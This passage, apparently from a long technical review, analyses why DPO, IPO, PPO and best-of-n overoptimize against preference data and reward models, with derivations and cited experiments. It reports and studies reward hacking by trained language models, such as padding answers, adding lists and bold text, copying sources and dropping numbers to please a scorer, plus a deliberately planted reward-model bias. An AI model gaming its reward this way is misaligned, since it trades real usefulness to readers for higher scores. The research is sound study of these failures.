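Under all four policies, $y_1$ is 900 times as likely as $y_2$ (allowing for rounding), so the log-ratio gap between winner and loser is 6.8 nats. DPO's loss depends only on this gap and $\beta$, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss is 0.41 for all four. IPO and SLiC also give every policy the same loss. At $\beta=0.147$, IPO's target gap is 6.8 nats, so its loss is zero for all four.

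Policy A usually writes the response that won. Policy B writes the unrated response $y_3$ 99% of the time, and its implicit reward for $y_3$ is $4.7\beta$ higher than for $y_1$, although nobody compared the two. Both policies have the same loss, even though B is better than A if $y_3$ is excellent and useless if $y_3$ is gibberish.

Policies A and C have the same KL divergence as well as the same loss, so measuring the KL doesn't distinguish them. A KL penalty would help somewhat. Among policies with this gap, it would favor D, which has the lowest KL and splits its probability almost evenly between $y_1$ and $y_3$. DPO is derived from an objective with such a penalty, but its loss contains only the rated responses.

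The loss allows policy B, but training doesn't necessarily lead to it. If each response had its own adjustable score, gradient descent would raise the score of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave $y_3$ alone. When the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ reached 6.8 nats, $y_1$ would have 97% of the probability. But in a neural network, responses share weights, so an update that makes $y_2$ less likely can also make $y_1$ less likely and $y_3$ more likely.

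### The general argument

Rafailov and colleagues extend this reasoning to any preference dataset. Put the log-ratios of all possible prompt–response combinations into one very long vector $v$. For each preference pair, let $q_i$ be a vector with $+1$ at the winner, $-1$ at the loser and 0 everywhere else. The loss of any direct method is then

$$\sum_i g\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top} v\big)$$

Adding a vector $u$ to $v$ doesn't change the loss if $q_i^\top u=0$ for every pair $i$. These vectors form the null space of the data, which is very large here because the Pythia experiment had only 92,000 pairs, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different 50-token summaries of each post.

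Not every such change gives a valid policy, because the probabilities for each prompt must add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if some nonzero vector in the null space involves only rated responses, and each prompt has at least one unrated response, then infinitely many policies reach the minimum loss while giving probability to unrated responses. They prove this by making some rated responses less likely without changing any gap, then giving the freed probability to unrated ones.

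The condition on the null space always holds, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Lowering the log-probability of every rated response to that prompt by the same amount leaves all the gaps unchanged. The paper describes this condition as the harder one to meet and gives conflicting preferences as an example, with $y_1$ beating $y_2$ once and losing to it once. Conflicting labels aren't needed to meet the condition, but without them DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows and has no minimum.

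### Where the probability goes in a small tree

The proof assumes that the probability of each response can be adjusted freely, which isn't true in a neural network. Rafailov and colleagues therefore trained a small recurrent network on a toy version of text generation. Each response was a path through a tree, made up of three choices with three options each, so there were 27 possible paths. They first trained the network to imitate three of the paths, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on a single preference between two of those three, using $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5.

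Training with each of the three losses moved a large share of the probability to paths outside the preference pair, mostly to a few of them. The preferred path could lose much of its probability along with the rejected one. In one DPO run the preferred path kept a substantial share, but three repetitions distributed the probability differently, which is expected when many policies fit the data equally well.

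A single preference is a deliberately extreme case. Real datasets also have few comparisons per prompt, but a language model can learn from comparisons on other prompts. The experiment had no gold reward, so it shows that probability moves to unrated responses but doesn't measure how much harm this does.

### Why the preferred responses become less likely

The same thing happens in language models. DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones, which seems to be the opposite of its purpose.

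Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the preferred responses are treated as samples from the reference policy, their average log-ratio equals minus the forward KL, so it must fall once the policy moves away from the reference. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, object that the preferred and rejected responses together more plausibly represent the reference policy, because developers often use it to generate both.

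A fall is still likely in that case. Let $F$ be the forward KL and $M$ the average log-ratio gap between winner and loser. The log-ratios of all the responses, winners and losers together, average $-F$, so

$$\text{average for winners} = \frac{M}{2}-F, \qquad \text{average for losers} = -\frac{M}{2}-F$$

The winners become less likely on average whenever the forward KL is more than half the gap. For example, if the gap is 10 nats and the forward KL is 8, the average log-probability of the winners falls by 3 nats and that of the losers by 13.

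In the Pythia experiment, win rates rose before they fell as the forward KL grew. Rafailov and colleagues conclude from this that some decline in likelihood is necessary for improvement, so falling likelihoods are not in themselves a sign of failure.

The exact responses in a dataset also start with tiny probabilities, so making them even less likely hardly matters. But the network can make whole classes of similar responses less likely and unfamiliar ones more likely. Whether this is harmful depends on what the unfamiliar responses are like.

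Song and colleagues give an example of the good case, in which both rated responses become less likely because the policy has correctly inferred that an unrated one is better. Three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, have the feature vectors $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the true reward is the first feature plus ten times the second, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints these weights in the opposite order, but then $y_1$ would be the best response and the example would not work.) The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$, and $y_2$ nearly always wins. A policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features can learn from this that the second feature is valuable. With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy writes $y_3$ 99% of the time, and the probability of the preferred response, $y_2$, falls from 33% to 1%.

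But suppose the second feature is length and $y_3$ is a padded summary that readers dislike. The comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ could be the same as before, and the same inference would produce a policy that nearly always pads its summaries.

Both outcomes also appeared in simulations by Song and colleagues. In one, 100 responses shared 16 features, and 10,000 comparisons covered only the first 50 responses. DPO and an online method both made the preferred responses less likely and the best response, which was not in the data, more likely. In the other, 500 responses shared no features, and the comparisons covered half of them. DPO raised the average probability of the uncovered half, although the data contained no information about their quality. This second result must depend on details of the training, because with a separate score for each response, a uniform reference policy and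 plain gradient descent, the uncovered responses would lose probability, as $y_3$ does in the three-response example.

### Near-certain preferences and IPO's fixed target

DPO also has a weakness on the rated responses themselves. When one response always wins, no value of $\beta$ keeps DPO's implicit reward gap finite, which is why IPO has a fixed target. The gaps that minimize the two losses already differ widely when one response nearly always wins. If a response wins with probability $p$, DPO's average loss on the pair is smallest when the implicit reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and IPO's is smallest when it is $2p-1$. Dividing these values by $\beta$ gives the log-ratio gap that minimizes each loss.

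| How often the winner wins | DPO's gap at $\beta=0.1$ (nats) | IPO's gap at $\beta=0.1$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 22 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 46 | 9.8 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 10.0 |
| 100% | no limit | 10.0 |

When each pair has only one label, every preference looks like the one in the last row. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic experiment by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not.

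Kruzhilov gives a related reason why consistent labels weaken the KL penalty. The $\beta$ in DPO's loss equals the strength of the penalty divided by $s$, a measure of how noisy the raters are. The usual derivation sets $s=1$. If the raters are very consistent, with $s=0.1$, training at $\beta=0.1$ corresponds to a KL penalty of only 0.01. A developer who switches from human raters to a more consistent AI judge and keeps the same $\beta$ would therefore unintentionally weaken the penalty.

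*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO's fixed target limits how far the winner and loser move apart, but not how probable either is. When the data contain too few constraints, which the paper says is almost always the case, IPO has many optimal policies and its KL regularization fails too. In the three-response example, policies A and B are both optimal because both meet the target exactly.

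The problem disappears if the comparisons cover every possible response. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives an explicit solution for IPO, assuming that every response has some chance of appearing in a comparison and that the true preference probabilities are known. A finite dataset of long responses is far from meeting these assumptions. This may be why IPO seemed less prone to overoptimization than DPO in the larger Pythia models, but its performance still declined early in the smallest one.

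### What the data must cover

Song and colleagues say that the reference policy has global coverage if, for some finite $C$, no policy makes any response more than $C$ times as likely as the reference policy does. They prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage to guarantee a good result, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty needs this bound to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy.

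Their counterexample for DPO has three responses, of which the reference policy never writes $y_3$. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by a small amount $\delta$ for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Their combined probability then falls short of one, and the remainder goes to $y_3$:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1-e^{-\delta/\beta}$$

With an error of 0.01, the policy writes the uncovered response 9.5% of the time at $\beta=0.1$ and 63% of the time at $\beta=0.01$. No amount of preference data would reveal the error, because it is equal for both responses in every comparison and cancels out.

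The KL divergence is infinite in this example. This can't happen with ordinary language models, which give every text some probability, but the guarantee for DPO still weakens in proportion to $C$. If the reference policy writes some response with probability $2^{-50}$, a policy that always writes it makes $C$ at least $10^{15}$, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) also warns that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where the reference probability is small.

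Reinforcement learning avoids this by penalizing KL on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the optimal policy's KL divergence can't exceed $2R/\beta$, because the penalty would then outweigh any possible gain over the reference policy. With scores between $-1$ and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, but DPO's implicit reward has no comparable bound.

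This is consistent with the proof in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training lead to the same policies. That proof requires reward models and policies to represent the same reward functions, but Song and colleagues limit only the reward model's scores.

To test whether the missing penalty matters in practice, they added it to DPO. Their method, HyPO, applies DPO's loss to the preference pairs and a KL penalty to unlabeled responses freshly sampled from the current policy. They trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with three random seeds, and GPT-4 judged the results.

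| Policy size | DPO win rate | DPO KL (nats) | HyPO win rate | HyPO KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 42.2% | 44.9 | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8B | 44.4% | 69.0 | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The fresh responses contained no information about preferences, so the improvement must have come from restraining the policy. But HyPO may have only kept the policies closer to their peak, and a larger $\beta$ in DPO might have had some of the same effect. HyPO's win rates were also below published results for PPO. Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may leave out another benefit of online training, such as reward models that generalize better than the policy.

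### Why the KL penalty is too weak

Even an exact KL penalty allows large errors, because KL grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Song and colleagues point out that when a policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is $K$, a response it writes with probability $q$ can be about $e^{K/q}$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. At 1 nat, a response that makes up a tenth of the output could be 22,000 times as likely. The reference policy would almost never have written it, so the preference data would probably contain nothing like it.

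*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a policy should be pessimistic about such responses, and that the chi-squared divergence is the right measure of how pessimistic to be, because it limits the error of a reward estimate on the policy's responses. The paper's method, χPO, adds the chi-squared penalty by changing one term in DPO's loss. With $z$ for the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, the implicit reward changes from $\beta\log z$ to

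$$\beta\,(z+\log z)$$

For large $z$, the reward now has to grow in proportion to $z$ itself. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With the chi-squared penalty added, the limit is about 11 times.

In an example from the paper, the reference policy writes a safe response half the time, each of two rare responses with probability $1/(2n)$, and a worthless response otherwise. The safe response has a reward of 0.5. One rare response has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. With $n=100$ comparisons, about 13% of datasets contain neither rare response, and in those cases the learner can only guess which one is better. The table shows what happens if it guesses wrong.

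| Policy | Safe response | Overrated rare response | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 | 0 |
| KL penalty only, $\beta=0.1$ | 40% | 60% | 0.20 | 2.75 |
| KL penalty only, $\beta=0.21$ | 83% | 9% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Chi-squared and KL penalty, $\beta=0.1$ | 93% | 3% | 0.47 | 0.54 |

With only a KL penalty, no value of $\beta$ raises the true reward above 0.42. A small $\beta$ gives too much probability to the overrated response, and a large $\beta$ leaves too much on the worthless one. The last two policies have the same KL divergence, so the choice of penalty can change true quality even at equal KL. DPO's policy at $\beta=0.1$ also makes both responses in the dataset less likely than under the reference policy, while χPO's policy makes the safe response more likely.

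Pessimism protects against bad guesses but does not raise the average reward. If the learner guessed correctly half the time, the average true reward at $\beta=0.1$ would be 0.50 with the KL penalty alone and 0.48 with the chi-squared penalty added. χPO is therefore most useful when networks tend to overrate unfamiliar responses.

The paper proves that, under Bradley-Terry preferences, χPO can perform about as well as any policy whose responses the data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on the worst-covered policy it might produce. For general preferences, the paper shows that no offline method can have a guarantee like χPO's.

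In experiments, the paper's authors trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries, using three seeds and GPT-4o as the judge.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

DPO and χPO were equally good at the standard setting of one epoch and $\beta=0.05$. With more training or a smaller $\beta$, DPO got much worse, while χPO declined clearly only after four epochs at the larger $\beta$. χPO also had a much lower KL divergence than DPO at the same $\beta$, so some of its advantage could come from staying closer to the reference model. χPO does better than DPO at equal KL in the worked example, but this experiment doesn't show that it writes better summaries at equal KL.

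### The bootstrapping hypothesis

Rafailov and colleagues also propose a token-level explanation. One can read a language model's score for a token as an estimate of the total future reward after choosing it. Each token's estimate then depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never follow it in the data. Reinforcement learning researchers call building estimates on other estimates bootstrapping, and it is a well-known source of error in offline training.

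The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the highest estimates count. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely under the reference policy, one with an estimated future reward of 0 and the other with 1. Their combined value is 0.62 at $\beta=1$ and 0.93 at $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, a single overrated continuation can therefore inflate the estimated value of all the tokens leading up to it.

The bootstrapping account could explain why quality falls further when $\beta$ is small and why ranking the dataset's pairs correctly doesn't prevent the decline. But the null-space and coverage arguments predict the same things. The bootstrapping account remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not test it separately and DPO never computes these estimates as a training step.

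### Is this just overfitting?

Policies trained without a reward model can correctly rank new pairs from the same source as their training data and still write bad responses, because their own responses no longer resemble those in the pairs. So although these policies have no reward model to exploit, their decline differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does badly even on new pairs from the same source. The two problems are related, since in both a model fits limited data well and does badly elsewhere.

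Ordinary overfitting doesn't seem to be the whole cause of the decline. Many of the Pythia runs peaked before training had repeated a single preference pair, so the policies had no repeated examples to memorize. Overfitting may well contribute in later epochs, for instance to DPO's fall from 55.8% to 38.0% over four epochs.

Several tests could separate the causes. If the policy is overfitting, its loss on held-out pairs should rise as quality falls, and more pairs from the same source should help. If the pairs don't cover the policy's responses well, the held-out loss could stay low, and labels on those responses should help much more than additional labels on old ones. A separate reward model trained on the same pairs could also be used to score the policy's responses. High scores for bad responses would suggest that the preference data favor the wrong feature, such as length, while low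 scores would suggest that the policy had drifted to responses that nothing in the data favors.

There is some evidence for the last possibility. The online round in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* improved the offline DPO policy without new human labels, so the preference pairs contained useful information that offline DPO had missed. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* similarly concludes from theory that overoptimization comes partly from a lack of data and partly from poor use of it.

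PPO's reward model also has the null-space problem, since preference pairs don't determine its score for $y_3$ either. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.147$, PPO would arrive at policy B if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 0.7 higher than $y_1$. But this requires the reward model to make that particular mistake and PPO to sample $y_3$ and receive the high score. If the reward model scores $y_3$ low, PPO stops producing it. DPO has no such correction, so a policy can drift toward $y_3$ even if a reward model trained on the same data would have given it a low score.

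## Which degenerate behaviors appear under each method?

PPO and DPO make answers much longer, and researchers have also found that PPO increases lists, copying and vagueness. Best-of-n can amplify the same behaviors. Unlike PPO and DPO, though, it can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so a rare exploit stays rare unless $n$ is very large. Most counts of these behaviors come from PPO and DPO, and they are reported by training step or $\beta$ more often than by KL divergence.

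### How common can a rare exploit become?

Best-of-n can only return a response that the reference policy generated in one of the $n$ draws. If a share $p$ of the reference policy's responses show some behavior, the chance that at least one draw shows it is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is at most $np$. The chance that best-of-n returns the behavior is therefore also at most $np$, even if the reward model always scores that behavior highest.

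Suppose the behavior appears in one of every 10,000 reference responses. At $n=100$, a KL divergence of 3.6 nats, best-of-n shows it in at most 1% of responses. A trained policy could show it in 47% of responses at the same KL. To see this, let the policy show the behavior with probability $q$ and otherwise write exactly as the reference policy does. Its KL divergence is then

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

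and setting this equal to best-of-n's KL gives the highest possible $q$.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Highest share under best-of-n | Highest share under a trained policy at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 63% | 92% |

The gap is so large because best-of-n can't concentrate its KL on one behavior. Raising the behavior's frequency from 0.01% to 1% of responses accounts for only 0.04 of best-of-100's 3.6 nats, and nearly all the rest comes from choosing among ordinary responses. A trained policy can use all 3.6 nats to make one exploit more common, so it can produce a rare exploit more often than best-of-n does at the same KL.

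A fairly small reward error could produce the 47% policy. If the reward model gave all other responses the same score and scored the behavior 0.9 higher, that policy would be optimal under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.1$. With an error of 1.8, the optimal policy would show the behavior almost every time. Best-of-100 would stay at 1% in both cases because it uses only the order of the scores.

Other methods that only select among the reference policy's responses have the same kind of cap. Khalaf and colleagues' formula for Best-of-Poisson implies a cap of $\mu+1$, which is also the method's average number of draws.

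PPO can reinforce a rare behavior only after sampling it, but a run with 20,000 updates and 32 responses per update samples 640,000 responses. A behavior that occurs once in 10,000 responses would appear about 64 times even if the policy never changed, and each high score would make it more likely. DPO can make such a behavior more likely without sampling it, because its loss doesn't determine the probability of unrated responses.

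### PPO and best-of-n with the same reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human preferences instead of a gold model's labels, and used the same reward models for best-of-n and PPO. They pretrained T5 language models with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters, using five random seeds for each size. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. The main tasks were Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue.

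Each ensemble averaged the scores of five reward models. All five came from the same pretrained model in a fine-tuning ensemble, and from different pretrained models in a pretraining ensemble. The main gold judge was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data. The table shows the average scores it gave on the dialogue task.

| Reward model | Best-of-32 | PPO, $\beta=0.1$ | PPO, $\beta=0.05$ | PPO, $\beta=0.025$ |
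|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single, 220M | 0.60 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, 220M | 0.64 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretraining ensemble, 220M | 0.69 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Single, 770M | 0.73 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Single, 3B | 0.81 | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 |

PPO reached much higher KL divergences than best-of-n, which stopped at 32 draws (2.5 nats) for dialogue and 64 draws (3.2 nats) for summaries. PPO's gold reward collapsed at these higher divergences when the reward models were the smallest ones. With the fine-tuning ensemble, lowering the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 cut the gold reward from 1.50 to 0.04.

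Best-of-n showed no such collapse, but it exploited errors specific to one reward model. On summaries, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored its own best-of-64 choices 2.2 points above a random draw. The gain was 1.7 points when scored by reward models from other pretraining seeds, so about a quarter of the apparent improvement was specific to the selecting model. The other models' scores still rose at every step up to 64 draws.

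Best-of-n avoids a collapse, but PPO sometimes scores higher. On dialogue, PPO with a suitable penalty had more than twice best-of-32's gold reward. On summaries, the result depended on the reward model. With a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, the best PPO run scored 1.73 and best-of-64 scored 0.59. With a single 220-million-parameter reward model, best-of-64 scored −0.24 and the best of the five PPO runs scored −0.40.

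### Lists, copying and vague summaries under PPO

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked for specific ways in which the PPO policies had changed, using the 770-million-parameter reward models. They found five behaviors that averaging over an ensemble did not prevent:

- On dialogue, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- On Reddit posts, summaries doubled in length.
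- The longest passage that a summary copied from the post also doubled.
- On news articles, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter.
- Those summaries also contained fewer numbers.

The preference data explain the increases in length and copying better than the increase in lists. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, and PPO greatly amplified both differences. But lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers, so the reward models must have learned to favor them indirectly, perhaps because lists resemble other things raters liked.

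The news summaries became shorter and left out numbers, while the Reddit summaries became longer. A short summary without numbers makes fewer claims that could contradict the article, so it can score well for consistency while being less useful. Whether PPO leads to padding or omissions therefore depends on the reward model.

At least one of these behaviors, writing lists, became common before the measured gold reward peaked. The policy trained against the pretraining ensemble at $\beta=0.05$ wrote lists in about half its answers and had a gold reward of 2.10. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.025 raised the gold reward to 2.29. Exploit onset therefore comes earlier here if it is defined as the point where a behavior becomes common than if it is defined as the point where gold reward peaks.

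The judge may have contributed to this gap, because it learned from the same preference data as the reward models and may also have overrated lists. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data, also judged the strongest reward models' policies, and its win rates showed more overoptimization at high KL.

Eisenstein and colleagues plotted these behaviors against training steps, not KL, and did not count them under best-of-n. The cap on best-of-n wouldn't prevent behaviors this common. If the reference policy writes lists 8% of the time, as in the preference data, then 49% of sets of eight samples contain at least one list. With a reward model that always preferred lists, best-of-n could therefore match PPO's rate at $n=8$, where the KL divergence is only 1.2 nats.

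### What best-of-n selects

Sampled answers give some idea of what best-of-n exploits. In the best-of-n experiment by Gao and colleagues, the selected answers to the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water changed with $n$.

| $n$ | KL (nats) | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
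| 10 | 1.40 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 2.43 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | 3.62 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | 7.01 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | 9.31 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With 30 or more draws, every selected answer is a fluent sentence that is wrong or off topic. With 100 or more, each reads like a dictionary definition. The proxy seems to have rewarded that style, and perhaps any mention of holes or moving air and water, more than correctness. None of the selected answers is padded or garbled. The unselected answer at $n=1$ is the least coherent, so selection improved the writing while moving the answers further from the correct one.

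This is one prompt and one small proxy, so it can't show how common such errors are. But it fits how best-of-n works. Best-of-n only returns answers that the reference policy wrote unaided, so its failures tend to look like plausible mistakes. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better, but they don't report how often this happened or at what KL divergence.

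Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found in *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) that best-of-n can also exploit a reward model's bias toward formatting such as bold text and lists. When a feature is already common, best-of-n needs few draws to make it more common. For example, if 40% of the reference policy's responses had bold text and the reward model always preferred bold text, two draws would raise the share to 64%.

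### Formatting under offline DPO, online DPO and PPO

The same study compared how strongly trained policies exploit a known bias. Zhang and colleagues first planted the bias in a reward model by adding a few training pairs in which only the preferred response had bold text or a list. When such pairs made up just 0.7% of the data, the reward model's preference for bold text, measured on pairs that differed only in formatting, rose from 57.5% to 88%, and its preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

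They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model with both biases. Offline DPO used 60,000 prompts in one batch and paired the best and worst of five responses from the starting model for each prompt. Online DPO split the prompts into three rounds and sampled responses from the current policy in each. The reward model scored the same number of responses in both versions.

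Online DPO increased the use of bold text and lists significantly more than offline DPO. After one round with 20,000 prompts, it was about as biased as offline DPO after all 60,000 prompts, and the bias grew in later rounds. PPO also ended with more of this formatting than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that online methods exploit a reward model's biases more efficiently because they keep exploring and adapting.

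That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't hold KL fixed. Online DPO reset its reference policy after each round, so it could move further from the original model. PPO started with a penalty of 0.01, while DPO used $\beta=0.1$. Either difference could have increased the total KL, and therefore the amount of formatting. The result still qualifies the advantage of online training, because the fresh samples that gave Tang and colleagues better quality at equal KL also let a policy find and reinforce whatever the reward model overrates.

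### Length under DPO

DPO makes answers much longer than its training data would suggest. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia models on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. Preferred responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in the dialogue data and 8% longer in the summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

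To counter this, Park and colleagues subtracted a length penalty, $\alpha$ times the number of tokens $|y|$, from the reward before deriving DPO's loss. With $\Delta$ again for the implicit reward gap, the loss on one pair becomes

$$\log\Big(1+e^{-\Delta-\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)}\Big)$$

If the winner is longer, the extra term accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha=0.05$, the pair's gradient weight starts at 0.27 instead of 0.5 if the winner is 20 tokens longer than the loser, and at 0.73 if it is 20 tokens shorter.

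The penalty brought lengths close to those of the supervised model and had no statistically significant effect on win rates at the same $\beta$. Penalized models with a small $\beta$ wrote answers about as short as those of ordinary DPO with $\beta=0.5$, but had a higher KL divergence and better win rates, by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. So a policy can move far from the reference without writing longer answers.

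Answers grow longer early in training. On dialogue with $\beta=0.1$, ordinary DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the supervised model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at that point, while length and KL kept rising. With the length penalty, the win rate improved steadily over two epochs and ended higher, at less than 40% of ordinary DPO's KL. Park and colleagues suggest that DPO quickly exploits the judge's bias toward long answers and then fails to learn more complex features of the preferences.

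### Does controlling length prevent overoptimization?

The steady improvement in that run does not establish that length causes DPO's decline. When Rafailov and colleagues tested the same penalty on Reddit summaries over a wider range of KL values, it did not remove the decline and might even have made it worse. At low KL, the penalized model also had lower win rates than ordinary DPO, although it did better once they corrected for length.

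The two results are compatible, because the penalized dialogue run ended at a fairly low KL and may have stopped before its decline began. The tasks also differ, and GPT-4 judged both, so its bias toward long answers could have affected either result. The wider sweep is better evidence on whether a decline occurs, and it indicates that DPO policies get worse in ways other than length.

Park and colleagues also tried to trace the long answers to DPO's implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own responses. They interpret this as a bias that appears only outside the training data, which would explain why checks on held-out pairs miss it.

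But part of that correlation would appear under any tuned policy. The implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens, and on the policy's own responses each token's expected log-ratio is a KL divergence, which is never negative. Longer answers therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has learned nothing about length. Responses from the dataset don't have this trend built in. This makes the doubling in length stronger evidence of exploitation than the regression is.

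The same caution applies to the finding by Rafailov and colleagues that length explains more of the implicit reward in small models and at low KL. They propose that a model with little capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features such as length. If so, padding should be among the first exploits to appear as KL rises, as the early growth in dialogue length also suggests.

DPO's loss may add to the problem. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's optimization process is sensitive to length, apart from any bias in the data. Its modified loss reduced output length by 10% to 40% and improved performance. DPO could therefore learn a strong length bias from mildly biased data.

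### Which failures come from the method?

The table lists the behaviors by method. Its entries come from different models and tasks, and none of the studies counted the same behavior under all three methods at a stated KL divergence.

| Behavior | Best-of-n | PPO or GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers | Not counted | Reddit summaries twice as long | Answers twice as long |
| Lists and bold text | Exploits the reward model's bias | Lists in about half of dialogue answers | Increase, larger with online training |
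| Copying from the source | Not counted | Copied passages twice as long | Not counted |
| Fewer numbers | Not counted | Found when the reward was factual consistency | Not counted |
| Fluent but wrong answers | Seen in samples for one riddle | Not counted | Not counted |
| Malformed output | At most $n$ times the reference rate | Rare in the audio task | Common in the audio task at low $\beta$ |

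Length and formatting biases appear under more than one method because they come largely from the preference data or the reward model. Switching methods therefore changes their strength but doesn't remove them. Correcting the reward is a more direct remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and kept only the first. This cut the model's preference for bold text from 89% to 54.5% with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons. They didn't train a policy against the corrected model, so it is unclear how well the correction holds up under optimization.

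Averaging the rewards from separately pretrained models prevented much of PPO's collapse on dialogue, raising gold reward at $\beta=0.025$ from −0.35 to 1.22, but lists still became more common. The collapse therefore came partly from errors that the reward models didn't share. Best-of-n is also exposed to such errors, but its cap limits how often it can exploit those that affect only rare responses.

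Malformed output is the clearest candidate for a failure specific to direct methods, because offline DPO trains without feedback on the model's own answers. In Stylianou and colleagues' audio task, DPO models often broke the required format, while GRPO models almost never did.

Some breakdowns are failures of training, not exploits. *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal* (2026) describes several in small models trained to answer clinical questions:

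- PPO's loss blew up within 31 steps in all four configurations, which used a batch size of one.
- GRPO collapsed on one 7-billion-parameter model between steps 250 and 500.
- DPO left two models 8 and 14 points less accurate than supervised training did. Their training loss fell almost to zero and then recovered, which the paper interprets as reward hacking followed by mode collapse, where a model produces only a narrow range of answers.

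The loss curves alone can't confirm that interpretation. The PPO runs provide little evidence about when PPO starts to exploit a reward model, because they became unstable almost immediately.

Shared biases also make the gold peak harder to locate, because the judge may have them too. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on pairs that differed only in formatting, GPT-4 Turbo favored bold text 89.5% of the time and lists 76%. In two examples, GPT-4 reversed its ranking of two answers after the lower-ranked one was given extra formatting. Human raters also tended to choose longer and more heavily formatted answers, but less strongly. With GPT-4 as the gold judge, as in most of the DPO studies, a policy that pads and formats its answers can keep scoring higher after their content stops improving. The measured peak would then come at a higher KL than the point where readers would start to notice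 worse answers.
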